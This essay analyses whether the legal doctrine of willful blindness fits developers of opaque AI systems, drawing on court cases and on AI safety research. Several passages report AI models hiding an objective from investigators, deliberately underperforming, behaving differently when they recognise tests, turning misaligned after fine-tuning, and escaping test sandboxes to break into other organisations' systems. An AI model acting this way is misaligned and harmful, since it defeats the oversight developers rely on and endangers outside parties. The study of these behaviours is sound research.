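# The limits of the willful blindness analogy for developers of opaque AI systems

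## What willful blindness is and why it is applied to AI developers

Willful blindness is a legal doctrine that treats a person who deliberately avoids confirming a fact as if that person knew it. Many statutes punish only people who act "knowingly", and without the doctrine a smuggler could avoid conviction by never looking in the trunk. *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court decision that set the leading test, traces the doctrine to English courts in the second half of the nineteenth century and cites an American trial judge's use of it in 1882. Nearly every federal court of appeals now accepts it in criminal cases.

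Some legal writers want to apply the doctrine of willful blindness to companies that build opaque AI systems, whose makers cannot tell from the internal workings why the systems act as they do. A developer learns much of what such a system will do only by testing it, and so has some choice about how much to learn. These writers argue that a developer who suspects a dangerous behavior and declines to run the test that would reveal it is in the same position as the smuggler. Critics reply that ignorance about opaque systems is often real, that a company's beliefs are hard to prove, and that other legal standards fit AI harms better. The strength of these objections depends on exactly what the doctrine requires, which two cases did the most to settle in the United States.

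### The courier and the deep fryer

In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the case of Charles Jewell, who had driven a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat. A stranger in a Tijuana bar, who gave only the name Ray, had offered him marijuana and then offered him $100 to drive the car north. Jewell's companion refused to drive it because the offer "didn't sound right". Jewell checked the glove box, under the front seat and the trunk, where he noticed an empty space he could not explain, but he looked no further. According to a federal agent, Jewell said he thought there was probably something illegal in the car, but since he had found nothing, the border officers wouldn't either.

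The trial judge told the jury that it could convict even if Jewell was not actually aware of the drugs, as long as his ignorance came entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth. The appeals court upheld the conviction. The majority reasoned that requiring positive knowledge would make deliberate ignorance a defense, which drug traffickers would exploit.

Four judges dissented, among them Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice. Kennedy imagined a child on vacation in Mexico whose mother hands over a gift-wrapped package. The child may firmly intend to carry it home without learning what is inside, but is innocent because nothing suggests that it holds drugs. Avoiding the truth is culpable only if the person already thinks the truth is probably bad. The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, now includes this point. Jurors must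 find that the defendant was aware of a high probability that drugs were present and deliberately avoided learning the truth. They may not convict a defendant who actually believed there were no drugs, or who was merely careless. Prosecutors need not prove that the defendant's motive for staying ignorant was to have a defense later, which matters for companies because their reasons for skipping a test are more likely to be cost or a launch date.

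The Supreme Court took up the doctrine in a patent dispute over a deep fryer. SEB, a French company, had patented a fryer whose outer surface stays cool. In 1997 an American competitor, Sunbeam, asked a Hong Kong manufacturer, Pentalpha, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything but the cosmetic features. The SEB fryer carried no US patent marking because it was made for a foreign market. Pentalpha then hired an attorney to check whether its design infringed any patents, but did not disclose that it had copied SEB's fryer. The attorney missed SEB's patent and wrote a favorable opinion, and Pentalpha began selling its fryers.

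SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe, which requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent. No direct evidence showed that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when it heard that SEB had sued Sunbeam. The Supreme Court ruled for SEB by eight votes to one, on a test with two requirements:

1. The defendant personally believed it highly probable that the fact was true, whatever a reasonable person would have believed (the belief requirement).
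2. The defendant took deliberate steps to keep from finding out (the avoidance requirement).

The justices inferred the belief from the circumstances. Pentalpha had done market research and thought the fryer worth copying. Its chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on many US patents and knew that goods made for foreign markets usually lack US markings. The Court could imagine no motive for the silence toward the attorney except to manufacture "a claim of plausible deniability".

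The lower court had also ruled for SEB, but the Supreme Court rejected its test as too loose. A "known risk" of infringement was too weak a belief, and "deliberate indifference" to that risk did not require any active effort to avoid knowing. Both corrections matter for AI because nearly every developer knows that its systems carry some risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* notes that the Court had never before held that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge, and that the holding could cover every federal crime that requires knowledge.

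### From knowledge down to strict liability

Legal standards differ in how much must be proved about the defendant's state of mind, and willful blindness is one of the more demanding. Suppose a company sells a chatbot for health questions, and the chatbot advises people with kidney disease to take painkillers in doses that injure them. A product manager approved the release.

| Standard | What the manager knew and did |
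|---|---|
| Knowledge | The manager has read test results showing the dangerous doses, and approves the release. |
| Willful blindness | Complaints from trial users have convinced the manager that the chatbot very probably gives dangerous doses. The team has a test that would settle the matter in an afternoon. The manager tells them not to run it, and approves the release. |
| Recklessness | The manager knows of a substantial risk of bad dosage advice, has no good reason to take it, and approves the release. |
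| Negligence | The problem never occurred to the manager, though a reasonable developer of a health chatbot would have checked for it. |
| Strict liability | The team tested dosage advice with all reasonable care and found nothing wrong. The chatbot injures a patient anyway, and the company pays. |

The Supreme Court has distinguished willful blindness from recklessness and negligence. A willfully blind defendant "can almost be said to have actually known" the critical facts. A reckless defendant merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent one should have known of such a risk but did not. In the chatbot example, the strength of the manager's belief and the order not to test together separate willful blindness from recklessness. Without that order, the manager is at most reckless, however strong the suspicion.

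People outside the courts treat these standards as interchangeable. When Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified in 2018 about the firm Cambridge Analytica's misuse of user data, Senator Richard Blumenthal called Facebook's conduct "in effect willful blindness" and, in the next sentence, "heedless and reckless" (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025, *A framework for blaming willful ignorance*). A court would have to choose between the two standards, because a plaintiff must prove different things under each.

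A single area of law can use more than one standard. Direct patent infringement carries strict liability, so Sunbeam could infringe by selling the fryers without knowing of SEB's patent, while Pentalpha's liability for inducing those sales required knowledge. AI developers are already subject to negligence law. An analysis in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, notes that they owe a general duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. But an essay in the magazine Noema, *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, argues that a developer who carries out the standard testing before release is unlikely to be liable if someone later defeats the safeguards and misuses the model. The willful blindness analogy therefore matters most where a statute or doctrine requires knowledge and a careless or even reckless developer would otherwise avoid liability.

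### Are avoiders as culpable as knowers?

The traditional justification for the doctrine is equal culpability, the idea that people who shield themselves from the truth are as blameworthy as people who know it. The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch has developed the most careful recent version of this argument, which Child (2021) sets out and criticizes in *Knowledge by any other name*. Sarch argues that the blame comes from two faults. A person who foresees a risk and could investigate it without undue burden first breaches a duty to find out, and later acts recklessly while still ignorant. Together, these faults can make the person as culpable as someone who knew.

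Child accepts much of this but resists the conclusion. He argues that equal blame does not turn one state of mind into another, and that a duty to find out could lead the law to impute knowledge in many cases of ordinary recklessness. For example, if an arsonist does not know whether a building is occupied, such a duty might require the law to treat the arsonist as knowing that people were inside unless the arsonist had first checked every room.

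Kennedy, dissenting alone in *Global-Tech* 35 years after *Jewell*, made a similar objection more bluntly: "Willful blindness is not knowledge". He argued that if Congress wrote "knowledge" into a statute, judges should not widen it by analogy, even if willfully blind people are just as bad as those who know. He was not sure that they are. He thought it "not obvious", for example, whether a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying is as bad as one who knowingly presents perjured testimony. He also saw no need for the doctrine, since a jury can infer actual knowledge from the way a person avoids confirmation.

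The majority in *Jewell* replied to that last argument that many couriers can truthfully testify that they do not know what they carry, so a jury that believed them and followed the law would have to acquit. That seems right, and it applies more strongly to a company that has kept information out of its own records. Kennedy's statutory argument is harder to answer. The majority in *Global-Tech* relied mainly on the doctrine's long history and wide acceptance, which explains why courts use it but does not show that avoiding a fact is a way of knowing it.

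Psychologists can test whether people actually blame avoiders as much as knowers. *Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing* (Kirfel, Bunk and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments about chief executives who launch a harmful product. In one story, a scientific study has shown that an enzyme in a new fertilizer kills wildlife. Some executives know what the study found. Others don't, either because the report they read never mentions the study or because the report mentions it and they decide not to look it up. Participants rated how responsible each executive was, from 0 to 10, and how likely the executive had thought the harm was.

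The first experiment had 201 participants. Based on its published regression estimates, average responsibility ratings were about 6.2 for the executive who was ignorant by accident, 7.9 for the one who chose not to look, and 9.4 for those who knew. Choosing ignorance added about 1.7 points. Participants also thought the executive who chose not to look believed more strongly that harm would follow, at roughly 4.0 against 2.4 for the accidentally ignorant one. They may therefore have assigned the extra blame for a suspicion they inferred from the avoidance.

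To check, the researchers told 395 new participants how likely the ignorant executives thought the harm was, either 20 or 50 percent. The extra responsibility for willful ignorance fell to about 0.9 points, a little over half of what it had been. Inferred belief thus seems to account for nearly half of the effect, though this estimate is rough because it compares two separate groups of people. Ratings did not clearly differ between a 20 percent and a 50 percent suspicion. This is awkward for the law, because people blamed the avoider more even at 20 percent, which is hardly the "high probability" that the belief requirement calls for.

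Part of the remaining gap between chosen and accidental ignorance comes from people's guesses about what the avoider would have done if informed. In the second experiment, participants thought the willfully ignorant executive was more likely than the accidentally ignorant one to have launched the product anyway. In the third, 194 participants were told whether the executive would have done so. When the executive would have launched regardless, the gap was much smaller but did not disappear.

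These judgments, made by online participants about invented executives, cannot settle what the law ought to do. They also support only half of the equal-culpability thesis. People readily distinguish chosen ignorance from accidental ignorance, but they still blame someone who avoids knowledge less than someone who has it. The later review by Kirfel and colleagues finds this pattern across the research. It also reports that people who avoid information receive less blame when it was costly to get, which will matter for AI tests that are expensive or slow.

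### The case for applying the doctrine to AI

The best argument for applying willful blindness to AI developers is the one the *Jewell* majority made about drug couriers. If only actual knowledge brings liability, a developer that tests its system and finds a problem is worse off in court than one that never looked. *Contributory Copyright Infringement*, a Columbia Business Law Review post (2026), makes this point about liability for helping others infringe copyright. It argues that an "actual knowledge only" standard lets AI companies ignore obvious risks, although they can prevent the harm far better than an internet provider can, since they can monitor and filter their training data. It also warns that liability without regard to knowledge would burden innovation. Willful blindness is attractive partly because it falls between those two rules.

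In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) see the same problem in the law of harmful speech. They say that liability that depends on knowledge may discourage developers from correcting what their models say, and suggest that a broader doctrine of willful blindness would help. The incentive is clear, though how developers would actually weigh the costs of testing is a separate question.

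Developers also have more control over their ignorance than Jewell had over his. Jewell could choose whether to open the compartment, whereas a developer decides which tests exist, which ones staff run before a release, and who reads the results.

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, tries to make the cost of looking measurable. Each procedure by which a company could establish a fact receives a score:

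score = (1 − error rate) / (1 + cost / reference cost)

Perrier measures a company's knowledge of a fact by the highest score among the procedures available to it, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score is above a threshold set for the legal context. A test with a 5 percent error rate scores about 0.86 if it costs a tenth of the reference amount and about 0.09 if it costs ten times that amount. Perrier defines willful blindness as choosing not to run a cheap and reliable test that was available, as when a manager orders staff to run no new screens. Courts can use this approach to ask whether the company's ignorance was easy to cure. However, it bears mainly on the avoidance requirement, because a high score shows that the company could have learned the fact but does not establish what anyone there believed.

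Some arguments that sound like willful blindness actually describe a less culpable mental state. *Operational Agency* (2026) contends that a developer cannot claim ignorance of risks recorded in its own system's logs, and that the law treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would reveal. If staff read the logs and took them seriously, the developer knew about the risks. If nobody read them, the complaint is that somebody should have, which is negligence unless someone chose to leave them unread because of what they probably contained.

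Lawyers who advise on criminal exposure accept that the doctrine could apply to developers, though rarely. According to *Artificial Guilt?*, a Just Security guide for practitioners, the key question for a developer who intended no harm is whether its response to known risks amounted to recklessness or willful blindness. General awareness that people might misuse a model is unlikely to be enough. The guide says a developer could face exposure if, for example, it receives repeated, credible warnings of specific and serious harm and still chooses not to adopt feasible, widely recognized safeguards.

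The analogy holds only if four things that were true of Jewell and Pentalpha are also true of the developer. First, someone must have suspected a particular fact, as Jewell suspected that the car held something illegal. Second, there must have been a way to learn that fact, such as opening the compartment or giving the attorney the whole story. Third, someone must have chosen not to learn it, which excludes people who never thought of trying or who tried and failed. Fourth, the choice must belong to someone whose state of mind the law can examine, such as Jewell, who was alone in the car, or John Sham, who withheld information from the attorney. A plaintiff or prosecutor would have to establish all four for an AI company that may have thousands of employees and a system whose behaviors nobody has fully listed.

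## Whether ignorance about opaque AI systems is genuine or chosen

Jewell suspected that the car held something illegal, and a longer search would have confirmed his suspicion. Critics of the analogy reply that the developer of an opaque AI system often has no such suspicion and no way to search that would work. In those cases, the developer's ignorance is genuine in the sense that nobody chose it.

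Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, made an early and sweeping version of this argument. Courts judge intent and foreseeability by reading e-mails, questioning witnesses and relying on common sense about why people act. These methods fail on a neural network, which learns its own patterns from data and spreads them across thousands of artificial neurons. Bathaee adds that the network's behavior reveals little about its makers' intent, because even they may not foresee what it will do. For example, if a firm's trading program manipulates a market, it may be impossible to show that the firm intended this.

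Bathaee was writing about intent, but the argument carries over to the Global-Tech test. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice under rare conditions. If nobody at the company suspected this, the belief requirement is not met and there is no willful blindness, however careless the company was. Suppose instead that an engineer strongly suspected it, but no available test would have exposed the behavior. The belief requirement is met, but the engineer has not avoided learning anything, so the avoidance requirement is not. The company's position is even stronger if the engineer runs the tests anyway and they find nothing, because the engineer may then conclude that the behavior does not exist. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, a jury cannot convict someone who actually believes that.

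The objection is valid as far as it goes. How much it excuses depends on how often developers are really in these positions.

### Surprises and failed searches

The best evidence that developers can be honestly surprised comes from experiments on emergent misalignment. Owain Evans, who directs the research nonprofit Truthful AI, describes them in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. In work published in 2025, Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained it a little further) on examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with code that contained security holes and did not mention them. The model then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that it praised Nazis and, when a user complained about a husband, suggested muffins laced with antifreeze.

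The researchers varied the data to find the cause. When they removed the security holes, the misbehavior disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code, say for a computer security class. The misbehavior seems to have spread from the deceit in the examples, since insecure code alone was not enough to cause it.

Before publishing, the team surveyed other researchers. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes Evans's description of the survey, which asked respondents to rate how surprising they would find each outcome on a long list that mixed the real results with other plausible ones. Respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans calls it a little survey and knows of no theoretical argument that had predicted the effect. Even a small survey like this records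 what experts expected before they knew the answer, which a court can rarely recover when it looks back at an accident.

A developer that had run this kind of training in 2024 could therefore say truthfully that it suspected nothing. That defense has since weakened. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reproduced the effect in a setting close to the company's own training, where a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts how misaligned its answers will be afterwards. Developers now know that the effect is possible, but it varies between models and even between repeated runs of the same training. Their knowledge is therefore closer to the "known risk" that the Supreme Court found too weak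 than to a belief that a particular model is very probably affected.

Other experiments test whether people who do look will find anything. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes a 2025 experiment in which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden objective. The model tried to get high scores from the automated scoring systems used in training, whatever users wanted. It learned of 52 invented biases in those systems, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate, and learned to conceal its objective when asked. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and samples of its training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find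 it.

This result is awkward for developers, because they have the access that the successful teams had and could discover things that a customer may not be able to. But a team of specialists investigating one model does not represent routine testing. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI investigator given the same challenge succeeded in 13 percent of attempts, and in 42 percent when the researchers pooled the findings of many investigators. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted hidden behaviors in 56 models and allowed an AI investigator ten guesses about each. It was right 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary conversation and 58 percent with the best additional tool. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team of human investigators looking for models that deliberately underperformed on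 tests misjudged most of the models it examined.

A developer can thus search in good faith and find nothing. The same numbers show that developers find more when they search more and use better tools, so some of this ignorance depends on how much they spend on the search.

### Models that recognize tests

Testing is less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored highest in its family. These scores measure how well models can tell the difference when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted.

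Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, collect evidence that they often do. Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition on about 26 percent of the problems in a standard coding benchmark, against under 1 percent of real conversations. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the gap that matters for safety claims as

evaluation differential = rate of a behavior in tests − rate in ordinary use

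Suppose a model schemes in 5 percent of test runs, and its developer claims that the rate in ordinary use is at most 10 percent. If tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25 percent. An average score over both settings cannot reveal this gap, because a model that always behaves well in tests and never behaves well elsewhere can have the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both.

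The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. In work by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research, suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehavior, and adding reasoning about being tested reduced it. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes robot control, one model acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. But *SayDo* finds that such suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested had at most small effects on some models' answers. Recognition can also make behavior worse, according to *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, because a model that takes a scenario for a puzzle or fiction may do things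 it would not do if it believed the situation was real.

Under the willful blindness doctrine, a model's ability to recognize tests mostly helps its developer. A company that runs standard tests in good faith and believes the clean results lacks the belief the doctrine requires, even if the model behaved well only because it recognized the tests. But if staff strongly suspected a dangerous behavior and chose a test because they knew the model recognized it, they would be doing what Pentalpha did with its patent search.

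### Four cases of ignorance

The ignorance in these examples falls into four cases, and only one meets the Global-Tech test.

| Case | Example | Result under the test |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuspected | A developer fine-tunes a model on insecure code in 2024. The model starts giving malicious advice on other subjects, which nobody expected. | The belief requirement fails. |
| Suspected but undiscoverable | Staff are nearly sure that a model has a hidden objective. They try every method they have and find nothing. | The avoidance requirement fails. |
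| Discoverable at a cost | Staff know that a model might help with a certain kind of cyberattack but think it unlikely. A month of testing would show that it can. The company releases the model without that testing. | The belief requirement fails. The company may be negligent or reckless. |
| Suspected and avoided | Staff think it very probable that the model can help with the attack. A manager cancels the test that would settle the matter. | Both requirements are met. |

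Many real disputes will probably concern facts that were discoverable at a cost, because thorough testing is slow and expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers now get days with a model instead of weeks. The head of one testing company said that a harder hacking test would require buying undisclosed software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. But cost does not excuse a manager who is nearly sure of a danger. The result depends on what people believed, so if a company keeps declining to run the same test as warnings accumulate, its case can move from "discoverable at a cost" to "suspected and avoided."

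Two sets of incidents in 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether a real company's ignorance is genuine or chosen. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal team had seen unauthorized communication and internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had also raised an alert on June 27, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In July the security team fixed the problems it knew about, and testing resumed.

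The classification depends on which fact is at issue. Some employees knew in May that agents were exceeding their limits, so they were not ignorant of that fact. These accounts contain no evidence that anyone thought it highly probable that the agents would break into another company, though given the warnings, it seems someone could have discovered this with effort. Letting an evaluation continue after an alert may be reckless, but it is avoidance only if someone also chose not to find out what the alert meant. Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI's own reports, and internal documents could change these conclusions.

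Anthropic's case is clearer. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations, beginning in April. Because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Anthropic did not know that the models had internet access, and had told them they did not. The review found these three incidents in about a day but missed a fourth, from January, which Anthropic identified in August.

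Anthropic did not suspect the intrusions until July, so the belief requirement for willful blindness was not met before then, even though the evidence was in its own records and turned out to be easy to find. Anthropic says that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped to reveal the problem sooner, which is a criticism of how careful it was. It investigated once it had a reason to suspect something, whereas a willfully blind developer would have avoided investigating.

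### Not knowing why and not knowing that

The systems' opacity explains little of the developers' ignorance in these incidents. Anthropic did not need to understand a neural network to learn that its test machines were connected to the internet. OpenAI later found rising rates of out-of-bounds behavior by reviewing records of the agents' reasoning and actions, which people and monitoring software could read.

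Bathaee's argument conflates a developer's ignorance of why a system acts as it does with ignorance that the system does something harmful, which the law can treat separately. Drug makers have sold medicines without understanding how they worked, while knowing their side effects from trials. Similarly, Evans says that nobody has a full explanation of emergent misalignment, but anyone who asks an affected model enough questions can see that something is wrong. The Global-Tech test concerns belief in a fact, and someone can believe that a model gives dangerous advice, and check or avoid checking whether it does, without knowing the cause.

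The distinction does not fully answer the objection. People who do not understand a mechanism do not know where to look for its effects, and a behavior that appears only in rare circumstances may not show up in any practical number of tests. Opacity is therefore a good excuse for missing rare or novel behavior, but a poor one for missing behavior that appears in ordinary use or in the developer's own logs.

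### Whether choosing an opaque method is avoidance

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) argues that developers choose opacity. It builds on work by Andrew Selbst and colleagues about abstraction, the engineering practice of specifying a component only by its inputs and outputs. An engineer can design a coffee machine that turns water and beans into coffee without asking where the beans come from. Abungu argues that AI developers make a similar choice when they specify a goal and let the system find its own way of reaching it. They could use decision trees or other methods that people can follow, but they usually prefer neural networks because these perform better. Abungu concludes that opacity should not excuse developers, because they accept it in exchange for performance.

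Abungu considers three objections. The first is that some of the unpredictability may be intrinsic to such systems. Abungu partly concedes this but replies that more reflective design could reduce it, and that ignoring known risks is still a choice. The second is that developers invest heavily in making their models interpretable, which Abungu regards as a late repair to a problem they created. The third is that the whole industry uses these methods, but courts have long held that a common practice can still be careless.

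The reply to the first objection is the weakest of the three. No decision tree can hold a conversation or write a program, so for most current products, developers can build only an opaque system or nothing. They still choose to build it, which may be a reason to make them liable for the results. Abungu's proposals accordingly concern negligence law.

Willful blindness requires more than choosing an opaque method, because its avoidance requirement concerns a particular fact. When a developer chooses a neural network, the dangerous behavior does not yet exist and nobody suspects it. The developer wants performance, and ignorance is a side effect. Pentalpha, by contrast, had already copied a particular fryer when it kept that fact from its attorney. If choosing an opaque method counted as avoidance, every developer of a large model would have avoided every fact about it, and the requirement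 would no longer distinguish one such developer from another.

A design choice can still be avoidance if it comes after the suspicion. Suppose staff see signs that a model is deceiving users, and a manager orders them to stop recording the model's written reasoning because of what the records probably contain. The manager has made the system more opaque to avoid learning a particular fact, which meets the test just as canceling an experiment would.

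### Good reasons for not looking

Someone who suspects a fact may be right to avoid confirming it. In *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that a defense lawyer who suspects that a client is lying and a doctor who suspects that a patient is exaggerating pain can both be justified in not investigating, because their roles depend on trust. If so, the drug courier is culpable because the courier has no adequate reason for avoiding the truth.

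Developers have some legitimate reasons not to investigate. A company that promises not to read its customers' conversations will miss some misuse, but the promise protects customers who have done nothing wrong. The law can also prevent some tests. Producing or possessing child sexual abuse images is a federal crime, so a developer that tested whether its model could generate them would risk committing that crime. It can still work with specialist organizations to search its training data for known images. If it strongly suspects a problem and neglects these lawful checks too, the legal ban no longer explains its ignorance.

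The Global-Tech test has no express exception for defendants who had a good reason not to investigate. A developer who did not investigate because a law or a promise forbade it would have to argue that complying was not a deliberate step to avoid learning a fact. A court might well agree if the law or promise came before the developer's suspicion.

The incidents of 2026 give developers another reason to delay testing, since the tests themselves caused the harm at both companies. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found evidence that its models might have reached the internet. A developer that postpones a dangerous test until it can contain the model is being careful, even if it stays ignorant for longer. This reason no longer applies if the developer releases the model before running the test.

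## Whether an organization can be shown to have believed

The belief requirement concerns what the defendant actually believed, but a company has no mind of its own. Since a 1909 Supreme Court ruling, American courts have instead attributed to a company what any one employee does or knows within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, points out that this rule covers the most junior employees, and even employees who disobey explicit instructions.

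A developer therefore cannot escape liability just by keeping bad news from its executives. If one tester establishes that a health chatbot recommends dangerous doses, the company knows it, even if the tester tells nobody senior. The rule is much less effective when employees only suspect something, because a prosecutor alleging willful blindness must show that the same employee both held the belief and avoided confirming it.

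### A suspicion divided among three teams

The Global-Tech test is easy to apply when one manager suspects the dosage problem, cancels the dosage test and approves the release. Suppose instead that three people on different teams each do one of these things. A safety researcher reads complaints from trial users, concludes that the chatbot very probably gives dangerous dosage advice, and writes this in her team's notes. An evaluation manager who has not seen the notes drops the dosage test to save a week. A product manager sees that the chatbot passed every scheduled test and approves the release.

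The researcher strongly suspected that the chatbot was dangerous and did nothing to avoid confirming it. The evaluation manager canceled the test that would have confirmed the danger, but suspected nothing and wanted to save time. The product manager thought the chatbot was safe. Under the single-employee rule, the company was not willfully blind, because no one employee both suspected the danger and avoided confirming it.

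Small changes to the facts reverse this result. If the researcher convinces the evaluation manager that the danger is real, and he drops the test so that nobody can confirm it, he meets both requirements and so does the company. If she runs the test herself instead, the company has actual knowledge.

The case is harder to judge if the evaluation manager tells the safety team to stop sending him concerns before a launch. He is deliberately avoiding information, but he may have no belief about doses. He is willfully blind to the dosage problem only if he already thought it highly probable. An outsider would struggle to tell these versions of the case apart, because the records of several would show the same canceled test.

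### Adding up what employees know

Some courts have tried to close this gap by combining what different employees know. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), in which the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a bank's conviction on 31 felony counts. The law required banks to report cash withdrawals over $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by presenting several checks at once, and the bank did not report these withdrawals.

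The trial judge told the jury that "the bank's knowledge is the totality of what all of the employees know". Under this instruction, if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rule, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that it would then be convicted for negligently maintaining poor internal communications. The First Circuit replied that large companies routinely divide knowledge among their staff, and that they should not be able to plead innocence by arguing that nobody put the parts together.

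Adding up what employees knew leaves the three-team problem unsolved. The company would then have the researcher's suspicion and the evaluation manager's awareness that he dropped a test, but nobody decided to avoid the truth. The judge in *Bank of New England* treated willfulness separately from knowledge, requiring the government to prove either that an employee willfully failed to file a report or that the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. Proof of such indifference would probably fail the Global-Tech test today, since deliberate indifference is not enough.

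Beliefs are also harder to combine than facts. Suppose three employees each start out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the chatbot is dangerous. Each then sees a different, independent warning sign that is six times as likely if the chatbot is dangerous as if it is safe. Each should now put the chance at 40 percent, but someone who had seen all three signs should put it at 96 percent. The company has enough information to justify near certainty, yet no employee thinks the chatbot is even likely to be dangerous. The Global-Tech test depends on what the defendant believed, so a court that attributed the 96 percent belief to the company would be inventing it.

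The court in *Bank of New England* did not have to go that far, because individual employees knew a great deal. A former teller testified that the head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because he was "a good customer". Other employees speculated that he was a bookie. In a 1997 article, the lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein relied on evidence like this to argue that the case and its predecessors implicitly presuppose willful blindness. On their reading, a court should combine employees' knowledge only when the company has been avoiding the truth. They warned that under the broader reading, courts would convict companies of crimes that require knowledge when the companies had only been negligent.

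Elliott's law student essay *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* criticizes both readings. The broad one covers innocent companies, such as a tax preparer that might file a false return because the one employee who knew about the error was out sick. The narrow one seems contradictory, since it requires a company to know something through its employees while also avoiding that knowledge. Elliott would instead ask whether management built internal controls that can take in the information the law requires. This test makes sense for a bank with detailed reporting duties, but it comes close to an offense of failing to prevent wrongdoing, which does not depend on what anyone believed.

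The contradiction is less serious than Elliott suggests. Diamantis distinguishes information from knowledge. Someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information needed to tell whether the total reaches five dollars, but does not know until they add the amounts. A company can likewise hold all the parts of a fact and avoid putting them together. But that avoidance is willful blindness only if someone strongly suspected what the parts would show, so the narrow reading still requires finding an individual who had that suspicion.

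Courts remain divided over the collective knowledge doctrine. Elliott writes that most federal circuits have adopted it but rarely apply it. Diamantis counts only one court that has unambiguously endorsed it in corporate criminal law since 1987, and notes that the Fifth Circuit rejected it in 2010. A developer's lawyers would have good grounds to contest the doctrine.

### Judging corporate knowledge by function

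Diamantis argues that both companies and prosecutors exploit this uncertainty. Under the single-employee rule, a company is safer if no employee knows too much, so it has a reason to spread information thinly and to limit the audits that would bring it together. Often this happens without any effort, because large organizations naturally scatter information and executives tend to know the least about daily operations. Where courts accept collective knowledge, prosecutors can charge a company with a crime that requires knowledge when it was only negligent in handling information. Companies may then overspend on compliance. One federal court said that attributing every employee's knowledge to the company "would likely paralyze a corporation".

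His alternative is a sliding test with two factors, effort and obviousness. Effort is what it would take for the company to gather the information and put it into usable form. Obviousness is whether similar companies gather and process such information. The less effort needed and the greater the obviousness, the more readily a court should treat the company as knowing the information.

This test gives a sensible answer in the three-team example. Passing the researcher's notes to the product manager would have taken almost no effort, and if other developers routinely do so, the test treats the company as having known of the suspected danger. It also excuses a developer for not knowing about a behavior that only years of research on the model's internal workings could reveal. But asking how burdensome a precaution is and what others in the industry do is close to the negligence question of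 what a reasonable company would have done. The comparison with other companies is also weak where only a few firms build the most advanced models, because a danger that none of them looks for would not count as obvious.

Diamantis has also proposed, in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), treating a company's algorithms as part of its mind. As Perrier describes the idea behind such proposals, servers, databases and algorithms can do for a company what memory does for a person, so the company knows what they hold. That is plausible for a monitoring tool that a developer installs to keep itself informed, but much less plausible for the model under test. If a developer automatically knew whatever its model had learned, it would know every hidden objective and dangerous skill in the model, and it could never be genuinely ignorant about an opaque system.

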